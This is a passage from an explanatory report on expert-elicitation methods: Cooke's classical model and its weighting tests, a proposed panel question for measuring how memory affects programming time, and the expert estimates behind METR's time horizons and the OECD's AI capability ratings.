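| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 6 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
| 4, 1, 1, 4 | 8 | 27.3 | 0.000005 |

Scores below 0.05 are conventionally a sign of poor calibration. Hanea and Nane found that 73% of 322 experts in studies before 2006 scored below this level.

Small differences between good scores mean little, partly because the chi-square distribution is only a rough approximation with ten questions. Hanea and Nane also give an example of two experts whose answers differ only in four medians. The expert who has all four exactly right scores 0.39 and the other scores 0.83, because an exactly correct median counts as falling in the lower of the two middle bins, which leaves the bins unbalanced.

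The classical model also rewards experts for narrow distributions. The information score compares an expert's probabilities with an even spread over the whole range. If rₖ is the share of the range that bin k covers, the score for one question is the sum of pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ) over the four bins. Ann's bins for the malware question cover 5%, 10%, 10% and 75% of the range from 0 to 100, so her score is about 1.2. An expert who answered 30, 50 and 70 would score 0.55. The analyst averages the scores over all the seed questions.

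When a quantity has no natural limits, the range usually runs from the lowest to the highest value among the experts' quantiles and the true answer, extended by a tenth of that distance at each end. An expert's information score therefore depends partly on the other experts' answers.

An expert's weight is proportional to

calibration score × information score, if the calibration score is at least α,

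and is zero otherwise. Cooke shows that a cut-off α is needed so that, in the long run, experts get their highest expected score only by stating what they really believe. The theory doesn't say how high the cut-off should be. The analyst tries different values and keeps the one whose pool has the highest calibration score times information score on the seed questions.

Suppose Ann's average information score is 0.6. Ben has bin counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2 and an information score of 1.2. A third panellist, Carl, has bin counts of 4, 1, 1 and 4 and an information score of 2.4. Multiplying each person's calibration score by their information score gives about 0.50 for Ann, 0.12 for Ben and 0.00001 for Carl. Ann therefore gets 80% of the weight and Ben 20%, while Carl gets practically none despite having the narrowest distributions. In the linear pool for the malware question, the median falls from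 34.8 gangs to 17.7. The 95% quantile falls only from 59.5 to 58, because Ben's 20% weight is enough to keep the upper end high.

The cut-off often leaves some experts with no weight. In 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the pool with weights set separately for each question has the same scores as the best single expert, which suggests that one person received all the weight. Hanea and Nane reply that experts with zero weight still help to set the range, and that the others have usually already contributed what they know. Still, an organisation that convened ten people to get a variety of views may be uncomfortable using only one person's answers.

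### Do performance weights beat equal weights on new questions?

The classical model chooses weights that do well on the seed questions, so comparing its pool with an equal-weight pool on the same questions favours it. On that comparison, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies. Performance on other questions matters more, but the answers to the target questions rarely become known. Researchers therefore hold back some of the seed questions, calculate the weights from the rest, and score both pools on those held back.

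Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, raised the issue and held back one question at a time. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, answered with a test that split the questions in half. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues (2014) later wrote a program that tried every possible split, and Colson and Cooke applied a corrected version to their 33 newer studies. Each test counted how often performance weights had the higher product of calibration and information:

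| Test | Studies | Questions held back | Performance weights won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen | 14 | One at a time | 9 of 14 |
| Cooke | 13 | Half | 20 of 26 runs |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | 62 | Every possible number | 45 of 62 |
| Colson and Cooke | 33 | A fifth | 26 of 33 |

Clemen's result could easily be luck. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would win at least 9 of 14 comparisons about 21% of the time. Cooke's result is less likely to be luck. The chance of 20 or more wins in 26 would be about 0.005, not the 0.0012 he gives, which is the chance of 21 or more. Even 0.005 is right only if the two halves of each study are independent, but the same experts answered both.

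Cooke objects that testing performance weights by holding back one question at a time is biased against them. Colson and Cooke illustrate the problem with a coin that lands heads and tails equally often. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2. They predict the full set of tosses equally well, so they get equal weight, and their pooled probability of heads is 0.5. If one tail is held back, the expert who expects heads gets four times the other's weight, and the pooled probability of the missing tail is only 0.32. A held-back head also gets 0.32, so the test always biases the pool against the result it has to predict.

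The bias is real, but the example makes it look large because the experts' errors are exact opposites. The bias also may not explain every unfavourable result. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used the same method on 28 studies in 2008 and found a significant advantage for performance weights, then found none in 40 studies in 2009. Cooke's 2016 supplement shows that many of the values in their first analysis don't match the published ones and that six of the 28 studies can't be identified, so their results are weak evidence for either side.

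Colson and Cooke's test is the most informative because it shows where the advantage of performance weighting comes from. When they calculated weights from 80% of the seed questions and scored both pools on the rest, the performance-weighted pool had about three quarters of the equal-weight pool's calibration score but twice its information score. The higher information score corresponds roughly to intervals a little over half as wide. The typical ratio of the combined scores was 1.44 in favour of performance weights, compared with 3.36 when both pools were scored on the questions used to set the weights.

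Performance weights do better if the user accepts the product of the two scores as the measure of quality. Someone who mainly wants to avoid understating uncertainty might prefer equal weights, which were slightly better calibrated on new questions. The test may also favour narrow pools. When a fifth of ten seed questions is used for testing, the calibration score is based on two answers and hardly separates good pools from bad ones, so the information score has more influence on the result. Colson and Cooke respond that the loss of power affects both pools equally. When Colson and Cooke used half of the questions for testing, performance weights still did better in 22 of 33 studies, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

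It is less clear that performance weights improve the best guess. Colson and Cooke report that in Eggstaff and colleagues' test, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions. These predictions reused the same 62 studies many times, so the number of independent results is far below 75 million. Cooke's 2008 reply mentions an earlier test that found no significant difference between the medians.

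Results vary widely between studies. When 80% of the questions were used for weighting, the ratio of combined scores ranged from 0.44 in a study of surgical procedures to 7.5 in one of flight-crew errors. Performance weights did better in studies where the best expert was well calibrated, while the number of experts and of seed questions made no visible difference. Hanea and Nane recommend equal weights if every expert on a panel scores very badly.

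Performance weights probably give narrower distributions with only a small loss of calibration, provided that someone on the panel is well calibrated. Cooke devised the method and wrote or co-wrote two of the three favourable tests, but Eggstaff and colleagues' results also support this conclusion. Colson and Cooke suggest repeating the held-back test within each new study and considering equal weights if performance weights do not do better there.

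### Seed questions for an AI panel

Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions, while Hanea and Nane now argue for at least 15 if the panel has up to 35 target questions and a full day. They think the best seed questions are predictions in the experts' own field that can be checked soon after the elicitation. Known results from the same field or predictions in a neighbouring one are reasonable substitutes, and known results from a neighbouring field are a last resort.

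For the malware panel, organisers could ask about:

- how many exercises in a hacking benchmark a new model will solve in a test due next month
- how long the fastest team took on exercises that the benchmark's developers have not released
- how many participants in an unpublished uplift study completed a task with and without a model
- how many days intruders typically went unnoticed, according to an incident report that is about to appear.

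A panel estimating the length of programming tasks could use tasks for which METR or another evaluator has unpublished human completion times. There is also some earlier work to build on in security. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) lists a 2012 study of information security risks among publications on the method.

Published benchmark results make poor seed questions because specialists may remember them or look them up. IDEA lets panellists consult any source in the first round, so organisers would need separate rules for the seed questions. When the answers already exist and the experts work remotely, Hanea and Nane recommend that a facilitator join each expert on a video call.

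In practice, the classical model works with quantities on a continuous scale, because scoring probabilities of single events requires many more seed questions and the standard software doesn't support it. Experts can give quantiles if they are asked "how many of 100 gangs" instead of "how likely", but this fails for rare events. If an expert's median is 1 gang, the only lower whole number for her 5% quantile is 0, and a 5% chance of fewer than zero gangs makes no sense.

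Four-step answers don't fit the model well either, because the model requires quantiles at fixed levels. An analyst can rescale the intervals to 90%, but the calibration score then depends on the rescaling rule as well as on the expert. Organisers therefore have to choose between the four-step question, which may reduce overconfidence, and a format with fixed quantiles, which lets them test for overconfidence properly.

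Even when seed questions are good, skill on them may not carry over to the target quantity. Every test described above used some seed questions to predict others in the same study, so the tests show only that skill carries over between similar questions. Hanea and Nane say researchers do not yet know how well experts extrapolate to neighbouring fields. They also cite two studies in which experts who were better at stating quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

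Performance weights are a particular problem for AI evaluation because seed questions need measured answers, and a panel's target is often a quantity that nobody can measure. Benchmark results are easy to find, so the malware panel's seed questions would probably be mostly about benchmarks, but its target also depends on the skill of criminals and the defences of companies. A benchmark specialist who knows little about criminal gangs could score 0.83 on the seed questions and be given most of the influence over the panel's estimate.

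Hanea and Nane advise balancing the seed questions across the disciplines involved or, if resources allow, using separate panels. A malware panel could answer five questions each about benchmarks, attackers and company defences. If the same people did well on all three sets, there would be some reason to trust their weights on the target. If different people did well on each set, it would make more sense to split the target into parts and give each part to the people who know it. However, five questions per set are too few to rank anyone reliably.

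Seed questions are useful even when organisers weight all experts equally. If a panel's pooled 90% intervals contain only 9 of 15 known answers, its interval for the target is probably also too narrow, and the organisers can publish the seed-question result next to the estimate.

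## How could a panel estimate the effect of memory on programming performance?

The memory factor compares how long a programming task takes with and without a given kind of memory. It can help AI evaluators interpret METR's time horizons. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people who knew the field but were new to the task's particular material, so a time horizon of ten hours means ten hours of a newcomer's work. Someone who had maintained the same code for a year might need far less time, and an evaluator could use the memory factor to work out how much less.

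### Three things called memory

Memory can mean what a programmer remembers about a codebase, such as where a function is or why a colleague rejected the obvious design. For an AI agent, which is a language model that works by running commands and reading the results, it can mean the text in the context window, which is all the agent can take into account at one time, or notes that the agent can read again in later tasks. Memory can also mean the computer storage available to a program. A shortage of it slows programming because the programmer has to make the code fit.

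Once the organisers have chosen a kind of memory, they can define the factor for one task:

memory factor = time without the memory / time with it

If a maintainer needs 10 hours for a change and an equally skilled newcomer needs 15, the factor is 1.5. A factor below 1 means memory hurts performance, for example because an agent follows notes about code that has since changed.

The question also has to state what the newcomer can use instead of memory, because good documentation or a helpful colleague would lower the factor. The organisers need a rule for newcomers who never finish, too. If they ask for the time by which half of 100 newcomers would finish, the question has an answer even if 40 give up.

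The speedup factor for one task is a poor guide to the factor for a whole job. Suppose memory cuts one task from 10 minutes to 1 and another from 10 hours to 8. The factors are 10 and 1.25, but the two tasks together take 610 minutes without memory and 481 with it, so the overall factor is 1.27.

### Experiments that switch an agent's memory off

An ablation experiment removes one component of a system and measures the change in performance. Memory is easy to ablate in an AI agent because the experimenter can delete the agent's notes and run the same task again.

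*VibeMemBench* (2026) uses 111 coding tasks from 90 software projects. The researchers had an agent work on earlier tasks from the same projects and distilled lessons from its attempts. They kept only the tasks on which such a lesson helped a reference model, then gave the same lessons to five other models. Four of the five solved more tasks, by 1.1 to 4.5 percentage points, and the fifth did equally well either way. All five confidence intervals included zero. These gains are small, given that the researchers had selected tasks on which memory could help.

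The number of steps an agent takes is the closest thing in this experiment to working time. All five models took 1.04 to 1.16 times as many steps without the lessons as with them. These ratios may overstate the value of the lessons, because when the researchers gave three of the models a passage of everyday sentences instead, those models also took fewer steps. One of them, deepseek-v4-pro, went from 50.3 steps to 47.1 with the everyday sentences and to 47.6 with the useful lesson.

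The results were worse when existing memory software had to find a useful record by itself. The researchers tested four such systems with three models, and in 11 of the 12 combinations the agent solved no more tasks than without memory. In one combination, its success rate was 5.5 points lower (confidence interval 0.5 to 10.6 points lower). Panellists therefore need to know whether the question is about the best notes an agent could have or the notes that current software would give it.

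Other experiments found larger gains. *Structurally Aligned Subtask-Level Memory for Software Engineering Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues (bug reports and change requests) from open-source projects. The agent started with an empty memory and stored a lesson after each stage of its work, such as finding a fault or editing the code. With four models from 2025, the share of issues solved rose by 4.7 points on average. The strongest model gained only 2.3 points, and it gained nothing from a simpler memory that stored one lesson per issue. *Enhancing Software Engineering Through Closed-Loop Memory Optimization* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate model to write useful notes, and reported gains of up to 5.25 points and a reduction in cost of more than 10%. Both teams tested memory they had designed themselves,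 while VibeMemBench tested other people's systems, which may explain part of the difference.

The value of memory also depends on the rest of the agent. Zhang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *Coupling Planning with Episodic Memory in LLM Agents for Software Issue Resolution*, tested an agent called PMCoder with and without memory, and with and without a planner that keeps track of the current stage of the work. They ran each version three times on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. The average numbers of issues solved were:

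| | Without memory | With memory | Gain from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without planner | 142.3 | 150.7 | 8.3 |
| With planner | 148.7 | 167.3 | 18.7 |

Memory improved performance more than twice as much with the planner as without it. The planner helps the agent retrieve the right information at each stage, but some of the larger gain may have come from the full system's ability to rerun a script that reproduced the reported bug. In one run, the full system's advantage over the basic agent was 10.3 points on issues with such a script and 3.8 points on the rest.

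PMCoder's memory contains only what the agent has read and tried while working on the current issue, so this experiment does not measure lasting memory. But it shows why a panel shouldn't be asked about time alone. The basic agent gave up or submitted an empty solution three times as often as the full system, and an agent that gives up early uses few steps. A comparison of steps alone, 51.9 for the full system against 47.3 for the basic agent, would misleadingly suggest a memory factor below 1.

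Converting success rates into a time factor requires a strong assumption. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 53.5% of issues without memory and 60.3% with it. If every attempt at every issue had those chances of success, an agent that kept trying until it succeeded would need about 1.13 times as many attempts without memory. But the agent might solve some issues every time and others never, in which case extra attempts would not help.

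None of these experiments covers long tasks. Annotators estimated that a human would need an hour or less for 455 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. In the run that Zhang and colleagues analysed by difficulty, the basic agent solved none of the other 45 issues and the full system solved two.

In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 132 participants to build two software projects with coding agents, in two sessions each. One group used MemoSync, which lets developers see and edit what the agent remembers. The other two used an agent with automatic memory or a file of notes that they maintained themselves. The MemoSync group performed better, but all three groups had memory, so the study compares ways of managing memory and cannot show how much memory improves performance. Nine developers also used MemoSync on their own projects for a week, again without a no-memory comparison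 group.

### Newcomers and maintainers

The largest measured difference comes from people. Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from one of METR's own code repositories, one of which they split in two. They compared how long the repository's maintainers and outside contractors took to resolve them. Four of the six resulting tasks have a time for both:

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Contractor's score |
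|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16.2 | 76 min | 1 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 min | 0.25 |
| 9-2 | 5 min | 69 min | 13.8 | 64 min | 1 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 88 min | 0.75 |

A score of 1 means a maintainer would accept the solution as it stood, while the solution that scored 0.25 still needed changes. The contractor for task 9-2 worked on a slightly different version.

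The ratios reflect more than memory, because the contractors and maintainers were different people. Some contractors also lacked general knowledge unrelated to METR's code. One did not know DVC, a tool the codebase used, and another needed a reminder about bootstrapping, a standard statistical technique. An equally skilled newcomer who knew both would probably have been faster. On the other hand, the contractor with the lowest ratio had not finished the job properly, so that ratio is probably too low.

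Applying a factor of 5 to 18 to longer tasks would be a mistake. The contractors' extra time was similar in all four cases, between 64 and 93 minutes, with an average of about 80. That would be expected if newcomers mainly need a fixed amount of time to learn their way around the code. If that time were 80 minutes, the factor would be 17 for a 5-minute task but only 1.03 for a 40-hour one. Knowledge of the code might also save time throughout a long task by helping a programmer avoid dead ends. These data are too limited to show whether it does, because the maintainer took 5 minutes in three of the four cases, and the only long task, which took a maintainer almost four hours, has no contractor time.

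Kwa and colleagues found that the models' success rates on these tasks fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Task 11 required simple comments in ten files and took a maintainer five minutes, but the models failed it in about 30 attempts. Kwa and colleagues suggest that time horizons may correspond better to the work of people who don't know the codebase.

### What "without memory" means over months

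A newcomer to a project lacks memory of it at first but builds it up while working, whereas an agent without lasting notes starts from nothing in every session. The effects of lacking memory in these two cases are different target quantities, and invented numbers can illustrate how much they can differ.

Suppose a project takes a maintainer 400 hours, and a newcomer needs 40 extra hours to learn the codebase. The memory factor is 440/400 = 1.1. Now suppose that a worker forgets everything overnight and spends r hours of each eight-hour day getting back to where they were. Only 8 − r hours are left for new work, so

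memory factor = 8 / (8 − r).

The factor is 1.14 if r is 1 hour, 1.33 if r is 2 hours, and 2 if r is 4 hours. If catching up takes all day, the project never finishes. The formula leaves out the time lost when the worker repeats forgotten mistakes or breaks forgotten agreements, so the real factor could be higher.

An experiment to measure the effect of memory would be slow and hard to design. In its trial of AI tools, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. That design would work less well for an agent's notes, because notes from one task affect the next. The experimenter would have to run whole projects with and without memory, and repeat them often enough to average out luck. By the time the results arrived, developers might have replaced both the model and its memory software.

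A panel can at least estimate r, which many programmers have experienced. In interviews before the MemoSync experiment, some developers said they wrote handover documents for their agents or explained the project again at the start of each session. People who do this regularly should have some idea of how long it takes.

### A precedent in software cost estimation

Software engineers have already used a panel to estimate multipliers like the memory factor. COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, predicts how much work a software project will take. Barry Boehm, who also helped to develop Wideband Delphi, based the original version on 63 projects in the late 1970s. Its successor, COCOMO II, uses this formula, as given in *Sequential Model Optimization for Software Process Control* (2019):

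effort = a × (product of the effort multipliers) × size^(b + 0.01 × sum of the scale factors)

Size is in thousands of lines of code, and a and b default to 2.94 and 0.91. Each effort multiplier describes one feature of the project. It is 1 for an ordinary project, and a value of 1.2 adds 20% to the work whatever the project's size. The scale factors appear in the exponent, so they affect larger projects more.

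One of the multipliers accounts for limits on the computer's storage. This is a memory effect in the third sense and does not measure how much programmers or agents remember. An older commercial model called ESTIMACS came closer to measuring programmers' memory, since its inputs included the developers' familiarity with the work.

COCOMO II has 17 effort multipliers and 5 scale factors, which is a lot to estimate from project records. Analysts tried to do this by regression, a statistical method that finds the values that best fit the data. Boehm, Abts and Chulani report in *Software Development Cost Estimation Approaches* that the results implied it was cheaper to write software for use in many products than for use in one, although reusable software needs more general designs and more testing. According to the survey, such data mislead because there are few projects, their features tend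 to occur together, and companies define and record them differently.

For the 1997 version of the model, the analysts gave the experts' estimates a weight of 90% and the regression results 10%. This removed the implausible results, but the same weights applied to every multiplier, even where the data were good. *Bayesian analysis of empirical software engineering cost models* (Chulani, Boehm and Steece, 1999) replaced the fixed weights with Bayesian updating. The analyst starts with a Delphi panel's estimate and revises it using the project data, giving more weight to the less uncertain source.

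For a single multiplier, the calculation is simple. Let p be the panel's estimate and d the estimate from the data, with variances v and w. (The variance is the square of the standard deviation and measures how uncertain an estimate is.) The combined estimate is

(p/v + d/w) / (1/v + 1/w).

The result stays near the panel's estimate if the panel agrees closely and the data are noisy, and moves towards the estimate from the data if the panel is divided and the data are clear. COCOMO II's analysts estimated all the parameters together because each project provides evidence about many of them.

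The new version used 161 projects and was considerably more accurate:

| Share of projects with an estimate within | 1997 version | 2000 version |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of the actual figure | 49% | 68% |
| 30% of the actual figure | 52% | 75% |
| 30%, after adjusting a for each source of data | 64% | 80% |

Bayesian updating may not account for all of the improvement. The project database may also have grown between the two versions, and the figures appear to describe the same projects that the analysts used to calibrate the model, which usually makes a model look more accurate than it is. The comparison is still encouraging, because the panel's estimates kept poor data from producing absurd results, and strong enough data could correct those estimates.

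The Center for Systems and Software Engineering at the University of Southern California, where Boehm worked, has built other models with the same steps. A talk by USC CSSE (2013) distinguishes models calibrated with both a Delphi panel and project data from models based only on a panel. A memory factor for months of work would, for now, be based only on a panel.

### Asking for hours

USC CSSE's more recent *COCOMO III Workshop Outbrief* (2018) also offers a good way to word the question. Its Delphi form on the extra work of making software reusable describes a project that needs 20 people when the developers intend to reuse components across that project. The expert writes down how many people it would need with no reuse, and how many with reuse across a wider programme. If the expert writes 24 for the wider programme, the multiplier is 1.2, and the expert hasn't had to estimate it directly.

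A memory panel could work in the same way:

"A programmer who has maintained this codebase for a year typically needs 10 hours for the change described below. Suppose 100 equally skilled programmers attempt it. They know the language and tools but have never seen this codebase. They can read the code, its documentation and its history, but they cannot ask the maintainers. After how many hours will half of them have finished?"

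Nobody can observe a maintainer who has lost her memory, so the newcomers take her place. Experts would answer in the four-step format, and the analyst would divide their answers by 10. For an AI agent, the question can describe the same agent with its notes deleted.

Asking about a 1-hour and a 100-hour change as well would be useful. An expert who answers 3, 12 and 102 hours for the 1-, 10- and 100-hour changes believes that lacking memory adds 2 hours to any task, while one who answers 2, 20 and 200 believes that it doubles the time. Their answers differ by only an hour for the 1-hour change but by a factor of almost 2 for the 100-hour change, so organisers who ask only about short tasks may miss the disagreement that matters most.

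The panel should include people who have seen programmers work both with and without memory of a project, such as managers who have handed projects to new teams and maintainers who have returned to old code after years away. Developers who have run the same agent with and without notes would be useful for estimating the effect on agents.

Asking panelists to rate the importance of memory from 1 to 10 would be much easier, but it would not produce an estimate of memory's effect on performance. In *Measure Before You Manage* (2026), a language model rated stored items on this scale, and the agent's software used the ratings, together with how recent and relevant each item was, to decide what to keep in context. Compared with dropping the oldest items first, this reduced repeated tool calls by about 0.4 per task over eight tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even if such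 ratings help an agent choose between items, an 8 doesn't mean that a task would take eight times as long without the item, or twice as long as without an item rated 4.

If a single author scores memory 9 out of 10 and planning 6, no experiment could show that the 9 is wrong, because it has no unit. Readers also cannot see how much other informed people would disagree.

### Averaging the answers

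The following numbers are invented. Five experts answer the question about the 10-hour change, and their best guesses are 13, 15, 20, 25 and 60 hours, which give memory factors of 1.3, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 6. An analyst could average the factors in several ways:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Median | 2.00 |
| Arithmetic mean | 2.66 |
| Geometric mean | 2.26 |
| Mean of the reciprocals, inverted | 2.00 |

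The analyst finds the geometric mean by multiplying the five factors, which gives 58.5, and taking the fifth root. This is the same as averaging the logarithms and converting the result back.

The geometric mean suits ratios because equal speed-ups and slowdowns cancel out. If one expert says that a task takes twice as long without memory and another says that it takes half as long, the geometric mean of their factors, 2 and 0.5, is 1, which means no effect. The arithmetic mean is 1.25, which suggests that memory helps even though the two estimates are equal and opposite.

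The arithmetic mean also depends on which way round the organisers ask the question. If they had asked for the time with memory divided by the time without it, the same five judgements would have been about 0.77, 0.67, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.17. The arithmetic mean of these reciprocals is 0.50, which implies a memory factor of 2.00 instead of 2.66. Their geometric mean is 0.44, or 1/2.26, so the geometric mean gives a memory factor of 2.26 either way.

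The geometric mean is the better summary of the factor itself, but the arithmetic mean is still right when somebody has to add up hours. If a manager knows that a change takes 10 hours with memory and thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected time for a newcomer is 26.6 hours. The geometric mean would give 22.6 hours, which is too small a budget on average.

One expert's answer of 6 raises the geometric mean from 1.77 to 2.26, so the facilitator should ask for her reasons before pooling. She may have imagined newcomers who didn't know the programming language, which the question rules out, and could then correct her estimate. She may have been thinking of a codebase with no documentation, in which case the organisers should state how good the documentation is or ask about both cases. Or she may be the only panellist who has watched a team take over somebody else's code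 and seen how often newcomers break things they don't know about. Then the other four might need to raise their estimates.

A later experiment could update the panel's estimate, as the project data did for COCOMO II. Because the memory factor is a ratio, the analyst would work with logarithms. The logarithms of the five answers have a standard deviation of about 0.6, which can serve as a rough measure of the panel's uncertainty. Suppose an experiment finds a factor of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale, so the true value probably lies between about 0.7 and 2.2. The experiment's variance is a quarter of the panel's, so the experiment gets 80% of the weight, and the combined estimate is 1.36.

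This calculation is valid only if the experiment and the panel estimate the same quantity. COCOMO II met that condition because its experts and its data both described whole software projects. An ablation on issues that take an hour does not measure the effect of memory over six months. If the analyst combined the ablation with the panel's six-month estimate anyway, the ablation would get most of the weight because it is precise, and the result would be close to the effect of memory on hour-long issues.

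## Which published capability results already rest on expert estimates?

Several widely quoted results about what AI can do already use expert judgement, although few of the organisations behind them follow a procedure as strict as IDEA or the classical model. Researchers use it to assess how long a task would take a person, how demanding a test question is, how much weight each ability should get, and whether a model could replace a colleague.

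### Task lengths in METR's time horizon

METR needs two numbers for each task to calculate a model's time horizon: how often the model succeeds and how long a skilled person takes. It then fits the curve

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The fit supplies h and β. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon, while β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 4 hours and a β of 1, for example, the model would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. If every task length were twice the true value, the horizon would be exactly twice too long.

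For most tasks, t is the geometric mean of contractors' successful attempts. Kwa and colleagues had to use researchers' estimates for 21 of the 169 tasks in the first version of the suite. The researchers based these estimates on trial runs that had not followed the timing rules and on the lengths of similar tasks. This process is much less structured than the reef elicitation, because one researcher produces the figure used in the calculation, sometimes after consulting an expert.

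The larger suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) relies more on such estimates for its longest tasks than the first version did. Only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times, compared with six of 14 before. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that expert estimates replace measured times for 29% of all 228 tasks. The share is therefore about 84% among the long tasks and about 20% among the rest. The long tasks matter most for the strongest models, which succeed at nearly all the shorter ones.

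METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares estimates of task length with later successful timings, for the tasks that have both. The comparison works much like a set of seed questions, because the researchers made their estimates before the tasks were timed. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4 of the "true" length, which METR took from the timings, so an estimate of 8 hours could easily mean anything from 2 to 32 hours. Single timed attempts were not very precise either, with 80% of them within a factor of about 3.

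Averaging several people's estimates might be more accurate than using one person's. In METR's statistical model, the average of four independent estimates would usually be within a factor of 2 of the true value. The real gain would probably be smaller, because people who read the same task description are likely to make some of the same mistakes, as the reef participants seem to have done.

METR could check estimates only for tasks that somebody had completed, which excludes most of the long ones. The factor of 4 may be too optimistic for a task that would take a person several days.

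Even random errors in task lengths can make a strong model look better than it is. Many of the tasks with the longest recorded lengths will be overestimates, so a model that solves them gets too much credit. METR tried two corrections. The first treated every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, which shortened recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%. The second added more random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizon without any error. This reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR considers the second correction very uncertain and cannot rule out any reduction from 0% to 60% for the best models.

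METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) argues that errors in estimated task lengths should barely change the doubling time of the long-term trend, even if they grow with task length, because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length. The note also reports a warning from Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, that a systematic error in the lengths of the long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

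Suppose the best model's horizon rises from 2 hours to 16 hours in a year, which is three doublings, or one every four months. If the researchers had overestimated how much time the long tasks take by a factor of 2, the second horizon would be 8 hours, which is only two doublings, or one every six months.

Kwa and colleagues found a shared error of this kind in SWE-bench Verified. Its annotators estimated how long each issue would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. For the easiest issues, their estimates were too low compared with the times METR's contractors took, which understated weak models' horizons and made progress look faster. The doubling time was about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues think the annotations may explain part of the gap.

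Critics have also questioned the measured times. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR relies on "an exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". The contractors had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Replacing a missing time with one researcher's estimate makes the sample even smaller.

Nguyen and Fithian examined a different assumption, that multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the results of 26 models and compared it with the human time. Difficulty generally rose with human time but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

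This may be because the time people take on short tasks includes a lot of work that has little to do with difficulty. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Nguyen and Fithian assume that the human times are accurate, so their analysis does not test the estimates. They also calculated an ability score for each model on a scale without units. After they stretched and shifted this scale to fit METR's horizons, the two matched almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). Errors in the estimated times might therefore make a horizon such as "12 hours" wrong while leaving the order of the models mostly unchanged.

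METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable when measured with the January task suite. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds more open-ended tasks and tasks with far longer estimated human times, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some of the new tasks also need people to judge the result. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored them and found none useful. A single result can therefore depend on judgement both for the length of the task and for whether the model succeeded.

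OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also groups tasks by estimated human time. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If these time estimates are about as accurate as METR's, many tasks are in the wrong group, since a task estimated at 3 hours could take anywhere from 45 minutes to 12 hours. The improvement over time is more trustworthy than the time estimates, provided OpenAI chose and rated the tasks the same way throughout.

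METR has also used estimated human effort to compare costs. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the work behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The agreement only weakly supports the estimate, because the model and the contributors may have relied on the same record of successful improvements. The contributors said most of their time had gone into ideas that failed, which such a record can easily omit.

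### Ratings of difficulty and ability

The OECD used a more formal panel of computer scientists to judge how AI would do on a test of adult skills. Stuart Elliott's *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* (2017) describes the 2016 pilot, which had 11 experts. The OECD repeated the exercise in 2021 and published the results in *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023). Experts rated whether AI could answer each question, discussed their ratings and could then revise them. They judged that AI could answer about 80% of the literacy questions.

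The numeracy ratings were much harder to interpret, because the experts had different ideas of what "AI" meant. Some imagined a single system that had to handle every kind of question, and others a separate system for each kind. Both groups could be right about the system they had in mind, so an average of their ratings would not describe either system. In response, the organisers clarified the task and brought in specialists in mathematical reasoning.

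The project also tried science questions from PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, but its later work moved away from asking experts about individual test questions. The OECD's *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) instead uses nine scales, including one for language, one for problem solving, and one for knowledge, learning and memory. Each scale has five levels, with a description of what a system at each level can do, and experts placed current AI at level 2 or 3 on every scale. The descriptions make it easier for experts to agree on what they are rating and to cite evidence for their ratings, but the levels, like ratings from 1 to 10, only give an order and cannot be converted into working time.

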